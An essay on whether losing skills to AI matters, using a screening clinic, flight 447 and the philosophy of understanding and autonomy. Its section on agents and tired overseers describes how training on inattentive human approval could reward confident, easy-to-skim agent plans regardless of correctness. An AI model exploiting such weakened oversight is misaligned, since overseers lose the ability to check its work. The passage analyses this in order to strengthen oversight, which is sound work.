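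The BEA examined 13 other cases in which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. None of those crews appears to have followed the official procedure, yet every aircraft stayed within safe limits. The pilots mostly held a normal cruising attitude or descended. A simulation of the first minute of flight 447 similarly showed that, without the copilot's inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but barely changed its pitch or height. Part of the competence flight 447's copilots needed was recognizing that the aircraft required little correction.

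Flight 447 was also a failed handover. The autopilot stopped working and sounded a warning, rather than giving a plausible wrong answer that the crew failed to question. The crash is therefore weak evidence about whether the clinic's doctors would notice an AI that was missing tumours without any warning.

The companies' legal responsibility is still in dispute. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal (2026) ruled that Air France had been negligent because some training was missing and some was unsuitable, and that this negligence had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. The court rejected the argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash. According to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), the ruling overturned a 2023 acquittal of both companies, and both said they would appeal. Airbus (2026) is taking its case to the Court of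 Cassation.

### How anyone knows that the AI is right

The case for letting people lose skills depends on the AI being correct, and somebody has to establish that it is. The clinic's figure of 90 in 100 comes from earlier scans. It is a good reason to trust the AI on this morning's scans if they resemble the earlier ones, but somebody has to judge whether they do.

Some mistakes also take a long time to discover. When the AI flags a cancer, a biopsy soon shows whether it was right, but a cancer it misses may not be found until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screening. Small numbers make a decline even harder to detect. Suppose 100 of the women the clinic screens each year have cancer, and the AI misses ten of them on average. Chance alone will typically move that number up or down by about three. A year with 15 misses could be bad luck or the start of a serious decline. A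 doctor who could read the 15 scans might notice that most of them showed the same kind of tumour, which no one could tell from the count alone.

A defender of the outcome view can reply that a national programme, with far more cancers to count, would detect the decline without anybody reading scans. This is a good reply for breast screening, provided that the pathologists who examine the biopsies can still do so without relying on AI. It is less convincing for work that can't be checked against later facts, such as a legal opinion or the design of a large computer program. For such work, the best check available is often the judgement of competent people. If they lose their competence, nobody will be able to tell whether the AI is still as good as it was.

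### Agents and tired overseers

AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, are harder to check than a system that reads one scan at a time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that developers can't test for every failure in advance, because nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take. Reviewing only the finished work also misses errors. They conclude that people need to supervise agents while they run, but that the way people supervise now weakens the abilities they need to do it.

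The person who gave the agent its task usually also has to approve its steps. After many requests, people stop looking closely at what they are approving. The agent's plans and actions also arrive faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Meanwhile, people do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose or never develop the knowledge they would need to recognise a bad step.

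Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make this worse. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback, and they often judge agents partly by how users respond. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident plans that are easy to skim, whether or not anyone intends it. Overseers will then have even less reason to read carefully.

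They call this a "potential" loop, and they have evidence for separate parts of it, such as users' preference for models that agree with them, but not for the whole loop in a working product. Some of their evidence that AI use erodes thinking is also weak, including users' own reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays, a task very different from professional oversight.

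Mitchell and colleagues argue that expecting better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary assumes advances that nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human ratings can't be relied on to solve the problem if the raters have stopped paying attention. This is a good answer to anyone who would depend on users' approval, but a developer who checked agents against independent records of success could avoid much of this problem. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to audit approvals against independent measures of how good the oversight was.

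### Four ways to miss an error

A missed error has at least four possible explanations, and each needs a different remedy. Discussions of oversight often treat a missed error as a sign of lost skill.

| Why the overseer missed the error | Example from the clinic | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She had not followed the situation | A doctor takes over halfway through a case without knowing what the AI has already ruled out | Time to catch up, and a display that makes the current state clear |
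| She deferred to the machine | A doctor sees a shadow but dismisses it because the AI did not mark it | Recording her own reading before she sees the AI's |
| She had lost the skill | A doctor would have spotted the shadow five years ago but no longer does | Regular reading without the AI |
| She never had the skill | A trainee has only ever read scans that the AI had already marked | Learning to read bare scans before relying on the AI |

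The clinic could often tell these apart by giving the doctor the same scan again months later, without the AI's marks and with plenty of time. If she finds the tumour, she has the skill, and the problem was probably deference or the circumstances of the first reading. If she misses it again, her results from before the clinic used the AI may show whether she could ever have found it.

Several of these failures can happen together. On flight 447, the captain returned to the cockpit a minute and a half after the emergency began. The BEA thought the copilot at the controls might have been following guidance bars on his display that indicated he should keep the nose up. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at that altitude. Simulator sessions could have helped them with that, but the captain still wouldn't have known what had happened while he was away.

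Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for all four. To help people follow what an agent is doing, they suggest that it finish a logical unit of work and present related changes together, instead of asking for approval at every step. To counter deference, they would have people write down their own view first, and would assign approval to someone who doesn't benefit from it. They want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI, and employers to choose overseers who already have the expertise. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and an end to output targets that penalise careful checking.

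Employers could also watch for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. They also propose planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses one could be given a break or retraining. Bainbridge had warned against something similar, because operators who see more failures, even artificial ones, will stop trusting the system. A clinic might limit that loss of trust by telling its doctors that errors will be planted and revealing each one afterwards. Users may resist some of these measures, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

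### Replies from the outcome view

Someone who holds the outcome view can accept that skill fades and still deny that the clinic needs skilled doctors. They can make three strong replies of this kind, each resting on an empirical claim that could be true for some kinds of work and false for others.

Overseers may make the results worse. If a doctor catches eight of the ten cancers the AI misses but wrongly dismisses nine of the 90 it finds, the clinic detects 89 cancers instead of the 90 the AI would have found alone. Gaube and colleagues accept that overseers can add errors and biases of their own, and the copilot's inputs on flight 447 are an extreme example. Experiments can measure whether people correct more errors than they introduce.

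Another reply is that machines can do the checking. Bainbridge already thought that alarms had to handle much of the monitoring, and Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks among their remedies. A second AI's performance wouldn't decline after half an hour of checking. But it would help only if it caught errors that the first one missed, and two systems trained on similar scans might miss the same ten cancers. The clinic could test for this by running both on old scans with known outcomes, though the results might not hold for a new kind of scan.

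Finally, the backup doesn't have to be a person. Bainbridge thought a plant should shut itself down automatically if that was simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. An aircraft can't shut down in mid-air, but a screening clinic can postpone its scans or keep a second company's AI in reserve. Whether that is enough depends on how often the main system fails, how long patients can safely wait, and whether the same fault, such as an outage at a shared data centre, would stop both systems.

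## The case that understanding matters even when the answer is right

Suppose the clinic buys an AI that never misses a cancer, never raises a false alarm and never goes offline, so the doctors never have to correct it or take over from it. If they then forget how to read scans, has anyone lost anything?

If an AI never failed, people who hold the oversight view should say that it doesn't matter whether doctors lose their skills, since they wanted skilled doctors in order to protect the results. People who hold the understanding view can still say that it matters. No such AI exists, and nobody could be sure that one would never fail, but the case is useful because it separates two reasons for keeping people competent that nearly always occur together in practice.

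It is hard to imagine this case without worrying about results. Much of the reluctance to let the doctors lose their knowledge probably comes from a feeling that somebody might need it one day. Understanding also helps people discover things. A doctor who knows why one kind of tumour is hard to see in dense tissue may think of a better way to look for it, so we also have to suppose that AI does the research at least as well as people would. If the doctors' ignorance still seems bad under these assumptions, the reason must be something other than correct answers.

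### The child and the faulty wiring

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a house that burns down because of faulty wiring. A fire officer tells the father the cause, and the father tells his young son. The boy's belief is true and comes from a reliable source, so he knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. But he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

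In *The Value of Understanding* (2011), Grimm suggests that the boy lacks a grasp of how things depend on one another. Someone who understands the fire can work out that it would not have started with the power switched off. Grimm makes the same point about Newton's second law. A student can know from a teacher that force equals mass times acceleration and still be unable to apply the law to a new case. Robert Nozick wrote that understanding locates a thing "in a network of possibility" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding*, 2021).

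A doctor who relies on the perfect AI is in the boy's position. She knows that a shadow is a tumour, but she may not understand what makes it one or how a harmless shadow would look different.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* explains Jonathan Kvanvig's distinction between understanding why something is so and understanding a whole subject, such as politics. An experienced radiologist understands why a particular shadow on a scan is malignant, and she also understands breast cancer as a whole. If she stopped reading scans, she could lose the ability to explain individual shadows but still keep much of what she knows about how tumours grow and spread.

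Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Kvanvig imagines a reader who learns the history of the Comanche from a book. He thinks she could understand it even if her beliefs were true only by luck and so didn't count as knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that luck undermines understanding as well as knowledge, and that understanding is a kind of knowledge. In *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (2014), he adds that a person who understands grasps the actual causal relationship, rather than a sentence about it. The dispute makes little difference to the clinic example, because both sides can accept that the boy knows the fact without understanding it.

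### Reasons to value understanding for itself

Something has final value if it's worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it's worth having because it leads to something else. *Understanding*, a chapter for *The Routledge Companion to Epistemology*, mentions the philosopher James Griffin's view that understanding is one of the few goods that make life worth living, along with accomplishment, pleasure and deep personal relations. A list like this records what people value on reflection but doesn't explain why they value it.

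One explanation comes from Zagzebski, who thinks that nobody can understand something without being aware of understanding it. If she is right, a doctor who understands a scan can see for herself that she has what she was looking for, while a doctor who only knows the diagnosis has to trust her source. But people are often wrong about whether they understand something. As Grimm notes, physicians once thought they could see how black bile caused melancholy, and astrologers still think they see how the stars affect our lives.

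Kvanvig explains the value of understanding by appealing to curiosity. People want to make sense of things, and understanding satisfies that wish in a way that a bare answer often doesn't. Understanding would keep this value even if AI were always right, because someone who hears the right diagnosis may still wonder why it is right. But if the value depends on wanting to know, a bored radiologist who never wondered about the shadows on a scan would lose nothing by losing the ability to understand them. An astrologer can also satisfy his curiosity with a false theory, whereas most of us want to make sense of the world as it is. Grimm suggests that Kvanvig may have the explanation backwards, and that we want to understand because understanding is good.

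Grimm's own explanation is that when a person understands something, her mind matches the world more deeply. Someone who accepts Newton's second law on trust has a true sentence in her head. Someone who grasps it can see that if the mass doubles, the same force will produce half the acceleration, so her thoughts follow the pattern of things themselves. Grimm compares the person who merely accepts truths to the Tortoise in a story by Lewis Carroll. The Tortoise agrees to every premise of an argument, and agrees that if the premises are true the conclusion must be, but never sees that the conclusion follows, however many more truths he accepts.

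This explanation seems the most promising of the three because it requires neither certainty nor curiosity. But it works only if a closer match with the world is good in itself. Grimm sees little reason to doubt that we value understanding because it helps us predict and control the world, but more reason to doubt that we value it on purely intellectual grounds.

People who think understanding is valuable only as a means to other things can also explain why it seems valuable in itself. For most of history, people who understood things did better than people who didn't, so we came to want understanding without thinking about its uses, much as a miser comes to love money for itself. If AI made understanding useless, our attachment to it would not be evidence of its worth.

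The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a surgeon in the early stages of a degenerative brain disease who forgets which blood vessel to use for a heart bypass and picks a suitable one by luck. The patient does as well as if the surgeon had remembered, yet we think less of this success than of one that came from skill. The example would be more convincing if the surgeon weren't going to operate again, because part of our unease is surely about the next patient. If he retired that evening, many people would probably still see some difference between luck and skill, but perhaps only in how much they admired him.

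A cleaner test is to imagine two clinics with the same perfect AI, the same costs and equally healthy patients. At one of them, the doctors can also recognize what the AI detects. Many people would probably prefer that clinic, and anyone who does, even slightly, thinks the doctors' understanding has some final value. But someone who holds the modest form of the outcome view could share this preference, because it only applies when the clinics are otherwise equal and doesn't show that the understanding is worth even one missed cancer.

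The value of understanding must also depend on what a person understands. Grimm points out that understanding why a feather fell one way rather than another isn't obviously worth more than profound knowledge that one merely accepts. Understanding why one particular shadow on a scan is malignant may be more like understanding why the feather fell as it did. Understanding cancer itself is more plausibly valuable, and the doctors might keep that understanding without reading any scans.

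### Achievement

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. People can understand something without achieving much. For example, anyone who sees a knee knock over an inkwell understands at once why the ink spilled.

According to Carter and Gordon's *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, Pritchard thinks that understanding why something is so always involves a strong intellectual achievement, and that this accounts for its special value. Grimm objects that when a fire chief investigates a fire and explains it to the owner of the house, most of the credit belongs to the chief. Even the owner's grasp of the explanation may owe more to the teacher than the learner, as when Socrates leads a slave boy through a proof in geometry. If Pritchard were right about where the value comes from,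 the boy's understanding would presumably be worth less because Socrates taught so well. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason to count achievement as a good separate from understanding.

In *The Value of Achievements* (2012), Bradford argues that a difficult process can have value even if an easy one would give the same product. Even when the product is a cure for cancer, she says, its value doesn't account for all the value of the achievement. She admits that difficulty is a strange thing to prize, since we usually try to avoid it. She explains its value through perfectionism, the theory that exercising characteristically human capacities is good in itself. Difficult work exercises the will, and competent work exercises reason. A review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that exercising the two together is worth more than exercising them separately. An exhausting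 task followed by an unrelated clever one wouldn't have the same value.

*Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects that this theory focuses too much on the will, and proposes that an achievement can exercise any of several human capacities. That version fits experts better. A radiologist with thirty years' experience may find a faint tumour with little apparent effort, and it would be odd to think less of her success because of that.

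On either theory, the clinic's doctors lose an achievement to the perfect AI, even if it explains every answer. In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm called this kind of loss an "achievement gap". According to Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Danaher and Nyholm think the worth of an achievement at work depends on how valuable the output is, how much the worker contributed to it, how much effort or commitment she put into it, and whether she acted voluntarily. Automation can reduce all of these except the last. It may leave people with less important tasks, require less of them, and weaken the connection between their work and the output. One of their examples is a warehouse worker who collects orders along a route planned by an algorithm.

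Nyholm gave Big Think the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A DeepMind employee, Aja Huang, placed the program's stones on the board, but no one treated him as the new champion. Huang was one of AlphaGo's main programmers and a strong amateur player, although Nyholm suggests that he may not have fully understood the rules. Still, someone who knew nothing about Go could have done the same job. Nyholm fears that more and more workers will end up in a similar position, carrying out decisions without supplying the intelligence behind them.

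Scripter accepts that some achievements will disappear but doubts that there will be fewer overall, because Danaher and Nyholm don't establish that automation will remove more opportunities for achievement than it creates. A doctor who no longer reads scans might achieve more as a researcher. This reply gets weaker as AI takes over more kinds of work, and it would be little comfort if AI did everything better.

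Even then, people could achieve things. Perfectionists point out that someone who reaches the summit of Everest by helicopter misses most of what makes it worth reaching, but people still climb mountains now that helicopters exist. The clinic's doctors could likewise read scans in their spare time, as other people do crosswords. They would still exercise will and reason, but no patient would need the result, so by Danaher and Nyholm's measure the achievement would be smaller. For a doctor who went into medicine to be useful, no longer being needed might be the worst part of the loss.

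### Autonomy

Scripter argues that cases like the warehouse worker's are really about autonomy rather than achievement, because people in such jobs become subservient to AI. The difference matters in practice because a worker who achieves little in her job can achieve something outside it, such as learning the violin, but that won't give her more say over her working day.

In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) uses a thought experiment much like the perfect clinic to ask what people would still need to learn. Yao imagines an AI that carries out any task flawlessly once given a goal, but has no authority to decide the goal, whose interests count or who must answer for the result. People would still need to be able to set goals, give reasons, challenge decisions, refuse or redesign an arrangement, and take part in the practices where they learn to judge. In one of Yao's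 examples, a public agency sends an applicant a clear and formally correct decision, but none of the staff he reaches can explain the reasoning behind the rule.

Even if the AI at the clinic were right about every tumour, a patient would still have to decide what to do about hers. If it is small and slow-growing, she may want to weigh the risks of surgery against the risks of waiting. She needs someone who can explain the finding and answer her questions.

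In this argument, understanding is again useful, this time because it lets people govern their own lives, which they can fail to do even when every answer is correct. Someone who judges work by its results could reasonably count the patient's control as one of those results, but then the number of cancers found would no longer be enough to tell whether the clinic was doing well.

Yao's conclusion depends partly on how the thought experiment defines a perfect AI. If the AI has no authority over goals by definition, then of course people must choose them. Yao acknowledges this and calls the boundary "the hinge of the argument". The boundary is reasonable because facts alone don't settle choices about goals, as with the antibiotics for the premature baby.

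Autonomy also requires only a modest amount of understanding. As Yao says, a patient can ask why a recommendation fits her case without knowing how to train a diagnostic model. By the same reasoning, her doctor needs to know what her kind of tumour does and what each treatment would involve for her, but he doesn't need to be able to find the tumour himself. So although autonomy is a good reason to have doctors who understand disease, it does little to justify keeping them reading scans.

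### Human capacities

In *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (*AI & Society*, 2025), Ferdman shares Bradford's perfectionism but focuses more on what sort of people we become than on single accomplishments. Ferdman distinguishes skills from capacities. Losing a skill such as basket-weaving, or even coding, may be harmless because it frees time for other skills. The core human capacities are the abilities to know, to create, to form meaningful relationships and to use one's will. Ferdman thinks losing these is always bad because exercising them is part of living well.

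Nobody can exercise judgement without something to judge. A doctor who gives up reading scans seems to lose only a skill, which might be no worse than losing basket-weaving, and she can still use her judgement on treatment plans. But if the AI then takes over the plans, and later the difficult conversations with families, she might shrug off each loss and still end up with very little that calls for judgement. Yao similarly argues that each successful delegation can remove another occasion to practise.

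Ferdman argues that leaving the doctor to practise on her own expects too much of individuals, because people need years of trying, failing and trying again to acquire skills and capacities. They usually also need a mentor to teach them how to do something and why it is worth doing well, and they need to be among people who value it. A trainee who has only a little experience of an ability can't yet appreciate what mastering it would be like, so she has little reason to pursue it. When enough people are in her position, the ability becomes less valued and fewer people teach it.

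Ferdman therefore calls deskilling a structural problem and uses the term "capacity-hostile environments" for places that make such learning difficult. We can't expect people to be "virtuous superheroes", a phrase Ferdman takes from the philosopher Carl Mitcham. At the clinic, even a determined trainee might find no unmarked scans on her schedule, no senior colleague who still reads them, and no exam that rewards the ability.

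This is a plausible account of why good intentions might not be enough, though Ferdman argues philosophically and does not measure how often it happens. People still work hard to master chess, even though computers have played better than any human for many years. But chess players have clubs, teachers and tournaments that exclude computers, which is the kind of supportive environment Ferdman wants, so chess is not the counterexample it appears to be. The example suggests that people can preserve an ability nobody needs if they build institutions for it.

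Perfectionism itself is harder to defend. A woman might be healthy, cheerful and loved while letting an AI do nearly all her thinking. A perfectionist believes she lacks part of a good life, even if she never feels that anything is missing. Someone who thinks a good life means feeling happy, or getting what you want, has no reason to agree. Counting the clinic's errors won't settle their disagreement, because both would expect the clinic to find the same number of cancers.

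### When no person understands

People already take experts' word for things they don't understand, as Hardwig's physicists did with one another's results. If the boy can take the fire officer's word about the wiring, why shouldn't the officer take an AI's? The usual answer is that the officer understands the fire, so at least one person does. Similarly, a patient may not understand her diagnosis, but her radiologist does. If the radiologists all rely on the AI, there may be no person left who understands the diagnosis.

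A fire officer in one town might investigate and work out how the wiring caused the fire, while an officer in another town gets the cause from a machine that is never wrong. Both officers tell the family the same truth, and the boy doesn't understand it in either town. Grimm's account suggests that understanding is good for the person who has it. If so, the second town is worse for its fire officer, but so far it is no worse for the family.

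The families do differ in what they can find out. In the first town, the boy can ask the officer how wiring starts a fire, and he could train under him when he grows up. In the second, he would have to ask the machine. He may learn more from it than the officer could have taught him if it explains things clearly, but if it gives only verdicts, he has no one else to ask. How much relying on AI differs from relying on human experts therefore depends a good deal on whether the AI can give explanations people can follow.

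Perhaps the AI itself understands the fire. It might well pass an ordinary test of understanding by explaining what caused the fire and what would have prevented it. Nyholm doubts that this would be enough. He adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man follows a rulebook to answer messages in Chinese without understanding a word of them. In Nyholm's version, the man gives the messages to a chatbot and passes back its replies, so the exchange looks intelligent though neither the man nor the chatbot understands it. If Nyholm is right, there may be no understanding left when people rely on AI for answers. Even if he is wrong and the AI does understand, the people relying on it still don't, and someone who values understanding because it makes human lives better has reason to regret that.

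There may also be value in someone understanding why something is so, even if that doesn't change the result. Aspirin relieved headaches just as well before anyone could explain how. Knowing why the sun shines doesn't make anyone warmer, but many people would think it a pity if no one knew. A few scholars are enough to preserve this kind of understanding, so it gives the clinic no reason to keep all its doctors in practice. The concern becomes pressing only when the last people who understand something are about to retire, or when no one ever understood it, as with a machine's mathematical proof that no one has read.

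A few scholars wouldn't be enough to protect autonomy, though. Yao warns that a community can preserve a handful of experts and still leave most of the people affected by a decision with no usable way to learn the reasons for it. So the doctors, teachers and officials whom people meet have to understand those reasons too.

### Explanations on request

AI might also give people more understanding than it takes away. A perfect AI could explain to the boy how a damaged wire heats up, at his level and as many times as he liked, much as Socrates did with the geometry. Yao mentions patient tutoring, translation and support for disabled users among the ways AI can expand what people can do. Suppose a hundred doctors lose part of their understanding of scans by using the clinic's AI, but it teaches a hundred thousand patients something about breast cancer. The world might then contain more understanding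 than before. Someone who values understanding for its own sake can't easily object, because a doctor's understanding doesn't obviously count for more than a patient's.

It is less clear whether people would want the lessons. Nyholm says many of his philosophy students can't be bothered with demanding texts now that an AI summary is seconds away. This is one professor's impression, but most people will recognise the temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a warning from the philosopher Carl Hempel that an explanation can satisfy the person who asked for it and still be a bad one. Even a perfect explanation may give a listener only the feeling of understanding. We can test whether she understands by giving her a new case.

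People also can't learn a skill just from an explanation. As Ferdman says, they generally have to practise. The boy could come to understand the fire well and still be unable to rewire a house. Nyholm likes a story in which an admirer tells the violinist Itzhak Perlman that he would give his life to play like that, and Perlman replies that he has given his. AI tutoring could make up for much of the understanding that doctors lose, but for much less of the skill and the achievement.

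Nobody can understand everything. Yao points out that most people no longer grind grain or navigate by the stars. Someone who holds the understanding view can agree, since a real loss may still be worth accepting. But a doctor who spends an hour keeping up her understanding of scans can't spend that hour on immunology or Greek. If she gave up scans and used the time well, she might understand more overall. So the clinic can't decide which skills to preserve based on the value of understanding alone.

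### What the patient might refuse to pay for

A woman comes to the clinic to find out whether she has cancer. Even if an AI could read her scan perfectly, training doctors to read scans and keeping their skills up would take time and money. If the clinic adds that cost to her bill, she could fairly object to paying for her doctor's intellectual life when she came for a diagnosis.

Her complaint is strongest against the arguments from achievement and the exercise of capacities, which mainly benefit the doctor. It is weaker against the argument from autonomy, because a doctor who understands her illness can help her decide what to do about it. She might gladly pay for that help but refuse to pay for the doctor's practice at finding tumours.

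Somebody other than patients could pay for this understanding. Governments fund astronomy and ancient history partly because people think such things are worth knowing, and this doesn't delay anyone's medical care. They could fund the study of scans in the same way, in universities and with old images, which would preserve the understanding and some of the skill without making patients responsible for either. Some doctors might also accept lower pay for a job that gave them time to read scans themselves, in which case they would be paying for their own benefit.

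## The view that some skills can be given up and others cannot

Nobody can keep up every skill, so people who want to preserve human competence have to choose which kinds to preserve. Hardly anyone would deny the selective view in general terms, because some losses are plainly harmless and others are serious. It is harder to find a test that sorts the doubtful cases, such as the clinic's doctors, and doesn't just repeat our existing judgments about the easy ones.

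### Appiah's kinds of deskilling

In *The Age of De-Skilling*, an essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025) argues that people use the word "de-skilling" for very different losses, most of which are benign in the long run. Telegraph operators stopped needing Morse code when the telegraph lines disappeared. Other lost skills, such as scrubbing laundry by hand, were drudgery. Appiah knows a neuroscientist who drafts grant proposals with a language model and wouldn't mind getting worse at writing them. The neuroscientist sees the proposals as a performance that funders demand and would rather spend the time on science.

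Losing a skill can also open a job to more people. The sociologist Richard Sennett studied a Boston bakery where, in the 1970s, Greek men judged the bread by smell and sight and burned their arms on the ovens. By the 1990s a mixed group of men and women ran it by tapping icons on a screen. The bread was still good, but the new workers earned less and knew they weren't really bakers. Whether this loss was benign depends on whether one asks the customers, the people who could now get the job, or the men who had been proud of their craft.

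Appiah worries about two other kinds of loss. In erosive deskilling, people rely on tools so much that their basic mental or perceptual abilities waste away, and they get nothing in return. This uses up what he calls reserves, the abilities people seldom need but must have when something goes wrong. He considers constitutive deskilling worse because it wears away the capacities that make us human, including judgement, imagination and empathy. He expects it to lead to shallower conversation, less patience with ambiguity, and people using stock phrases instead of searching for the right word, rather than to spectacular failures.

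Losing a reserve skill and losing judgement call for different remedies, because a few people can keep a reserve skill for everyone else. The US Naval Academy brought back basic lessons in navigating by the stars because it feared that an enemy might jam GPS. Most sailors will never use a sextant at sea, but Appiah thinks a fleet may need only a handful who can. A few people with good judgement can't make up for its loss in the rest of the population, because everyone needs judgement every day. People who hold the selective view therefore have to decide how many people should keep a skill, as well as whether anyone should.

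Appiah's categories are harder to apply to the clinic. The decline in its doctors' reading uses up a reserve in the way he fears. But the clinic as a whole finds more cancers than before, and by his definition a loss with a compensating gain isn't erosive. He also doesn't say how to tell which capacities make us human. He concludes that the one skill we must not lose is knowing which skills matter, which is probably true but doesn't help the clinic decide what to do.

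### A test based on autonomy

A 2026 conference paper, *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, proposes a more definite test. It begins with a contrast. Letting a robot vacuum the floor or a calculator do the sums looks harmless, whereas asking a language model whom to date, or having it write one's first academic essay, does not. The paper's explanation is that people should avoid losing *fundamental* skills, the ones that make up individual or collective autonomy. It names three classes:

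1. General capacities for making informed decisions over the course of a life.
2. Skills for reaching and maintaining democratic decisions in a community.
3. Skills that AI can't simulate in the first place, such as moral thinking and decisions based on values.

The first of the paper's four arguments for this view concerns unhealthy dependence. People depend on others for nearly everything, so the argument has to explain when dependence is unhealthy. One plausible answer is that it is unhealthy when a person can no longer tell whether it serves her. Someone who relies on a bad plumber will notice the leak and can hire another, but someone who relies on a chatbot to decide whom to trust could notice bad advice only by using judgement she no longer exercises. This is a reason to protect general decision-making, but not skills like plumbing.

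The second argument imagines an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can knock out electronics over a wide area. After a pulse, people would have to manage without AI, and it would be too late to start learning how. This is a good reason to keep some skills, but they seem to be different from the ones that cannot be given up under the theory. Survivors would need to purify water and set broken bones more urgently than to write essays. They would also have to make decisions together about food and shelter, which does fit the second class, though in the first week a town could manage without good debaters more easily than without good plumbers.

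The argument from the value of autonomy fits the test best, and it still applies if the AI is always right. People want their lives to go well, but they also want to run them. A woman whose AI picks a better job and a better husband than she would have picked might still feel that she had missed something. But people also use their autonomy to delegate, as when they hire a financial adviser, and few people think less of them for it. A person can probably delegate a decision freely only while she is still able to take back control of it.

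The fourth argument appeals to the right to an open future. The philosopher Joel Feinberg popularized the phrase in 1980, arguing that adults shouldn't close off a child's options before the child is old enough to choose among them. A girl who never learns to build an argument because AI always did it for her has lost options she never agreed to give up. This makes never-skilling worse than deskilling, since an adult who lets a skill lapse at least had it and chose to let it go. But the right can't cover every skill. Time spent learning to write essays can't be spent learning the violin, so every upbringing rules out some options. It makes more sense as a right to broad abilities that keep many options open.

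The third class is a problem for the theory. If AI really can't do moral thinking, it can give correct moral answers only by luck, so even someone who cares only about results would want people to keep the skill. If AI can do moral thinking, this reason for keeping the skill no longer applies. Chatbots already give moral advice, and some of it is sensible. Perhaps that advice doesn't come from real moral thinking, but then defenders of the theory have to explain why that matters when the advice is good.

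Another objection is that almost any skill adds something to a person's control over her life. Someone who can cook, drive and mend a bicycle has more choices than someone who can't. If every such skill counts, the test rules out even robot vacuum cleaners. If only very general capacities count, the test lets people lose almost any particular skill, because no single skill is essential to those capacities.

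### Five test cases

Five everyday skills show how far the test goes. The table sets it beside Appiah's question about reserves, because the two don't always agree.

| Skill | Does it support autonomy? | Does anyone need it when the device fails? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remembering phone numbers | Hardly at all | One or two numbers, which a card in a wallet can supply | People can give it up |
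| Spelling | Very little for an adult, perhaps more for a child learning to read | Rarely | Clear for adults, unclear for children |
| Long division | Very little in itself | Rarely, since a rough estimate is usually enough | Depends on what else children learn from it |
| Reading an electrocardiogram | Very little | Yes, sometimes within minutes | The two questions give opposite answers |
| Writing a first essay | A good deal | Not urgently | Students should keep doing it |

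People can clearly give up memorizing phone numbers, though a small child who might get lost should probably still learn one. The case is nearly as clear for spelling in adults, because a man who spells badly and uses a spellchecker can still vote, argue and read contracts. A six-year-old who learns to spell is learning to connect sounds with letters, which she also needs for reading. If spelling practice helps her to read, it matters a lot, because an adult who can't read depends on somebody else for every document she signs.

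The electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, is a harder case. For decades, machines have printed a suggested reading alongside the trace. When a patient has chest pain, a paramedic uses the electrocardiogram to decide whether to drive straight to a hospital that can open a blocked artery. Under the autonomy test, paramedics may give up the skill of reading it themselves, because it doesn't help them run their own lives and patients don't need it to make an informed choice. But if the software fails during a heart attack, the reading can't wait until morning, as it could with a mammogram. By the pulse argument, paramedics should keep the skill, even though it doesn't meet the definition of a fundamental skill.

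A supporter could reply that the theory identifies skills everyone should have, and that hospitals can keep other skills for safety. That is reasonable, but it means the theory doesn't help decide whether the clinic's doctors should keep reading scans, which was one of the cases that needed a test.

The theory's own example of a skill that can't be given up is writing a first essay, and that seems right. Appiah says the term paper teaches students to build an argument step by step and weigh evidence, which is hard to teach in conversation. Nobody needs the essay itself after the teacher has marked it. Yet the neuroscientist's grant proposals require the same skills, and Appiah thinks writing those can be given up. The difference must be that the neuroscientist learned to argue long ago and still does it in his research, while the student hasn't learned yet.

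So the test applies to a person at a certain stage, and the same task can be fundamental for one person and drudgery for another. This makes the test more sensible but less definite. Teachers can't use it to decide whether a student may use AI for her tenth essay, or whether she loses anything by writing the draft herself and asking AI to criticise it. They would have to find out how much practice is enough, which they can't work out from the idea of autonomy.

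### Small skills that train larger ones

Long division, which Appiah lists among the things that few of us miss, gives children practice in estimating. A child dividing 1,994 by 38 estimates that 38 goes into 199 about five times, multiplies to check, subtracts, and repeats the process with what is left until she gets 52 and a remainder of 18. Nobody needs her answer, but someone who can estimate is more likely to notice when a machine shows a silly result, which few students did when they used the rigged calculator.

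Long division might still be a poor way to learn to spot wrong answers. A school could teach one class long division and give another the same number of hours of estimation with calculators, then test which children are better at spotting wrong answers. If the second class did as well, the school could drop long division without losing that benefit.

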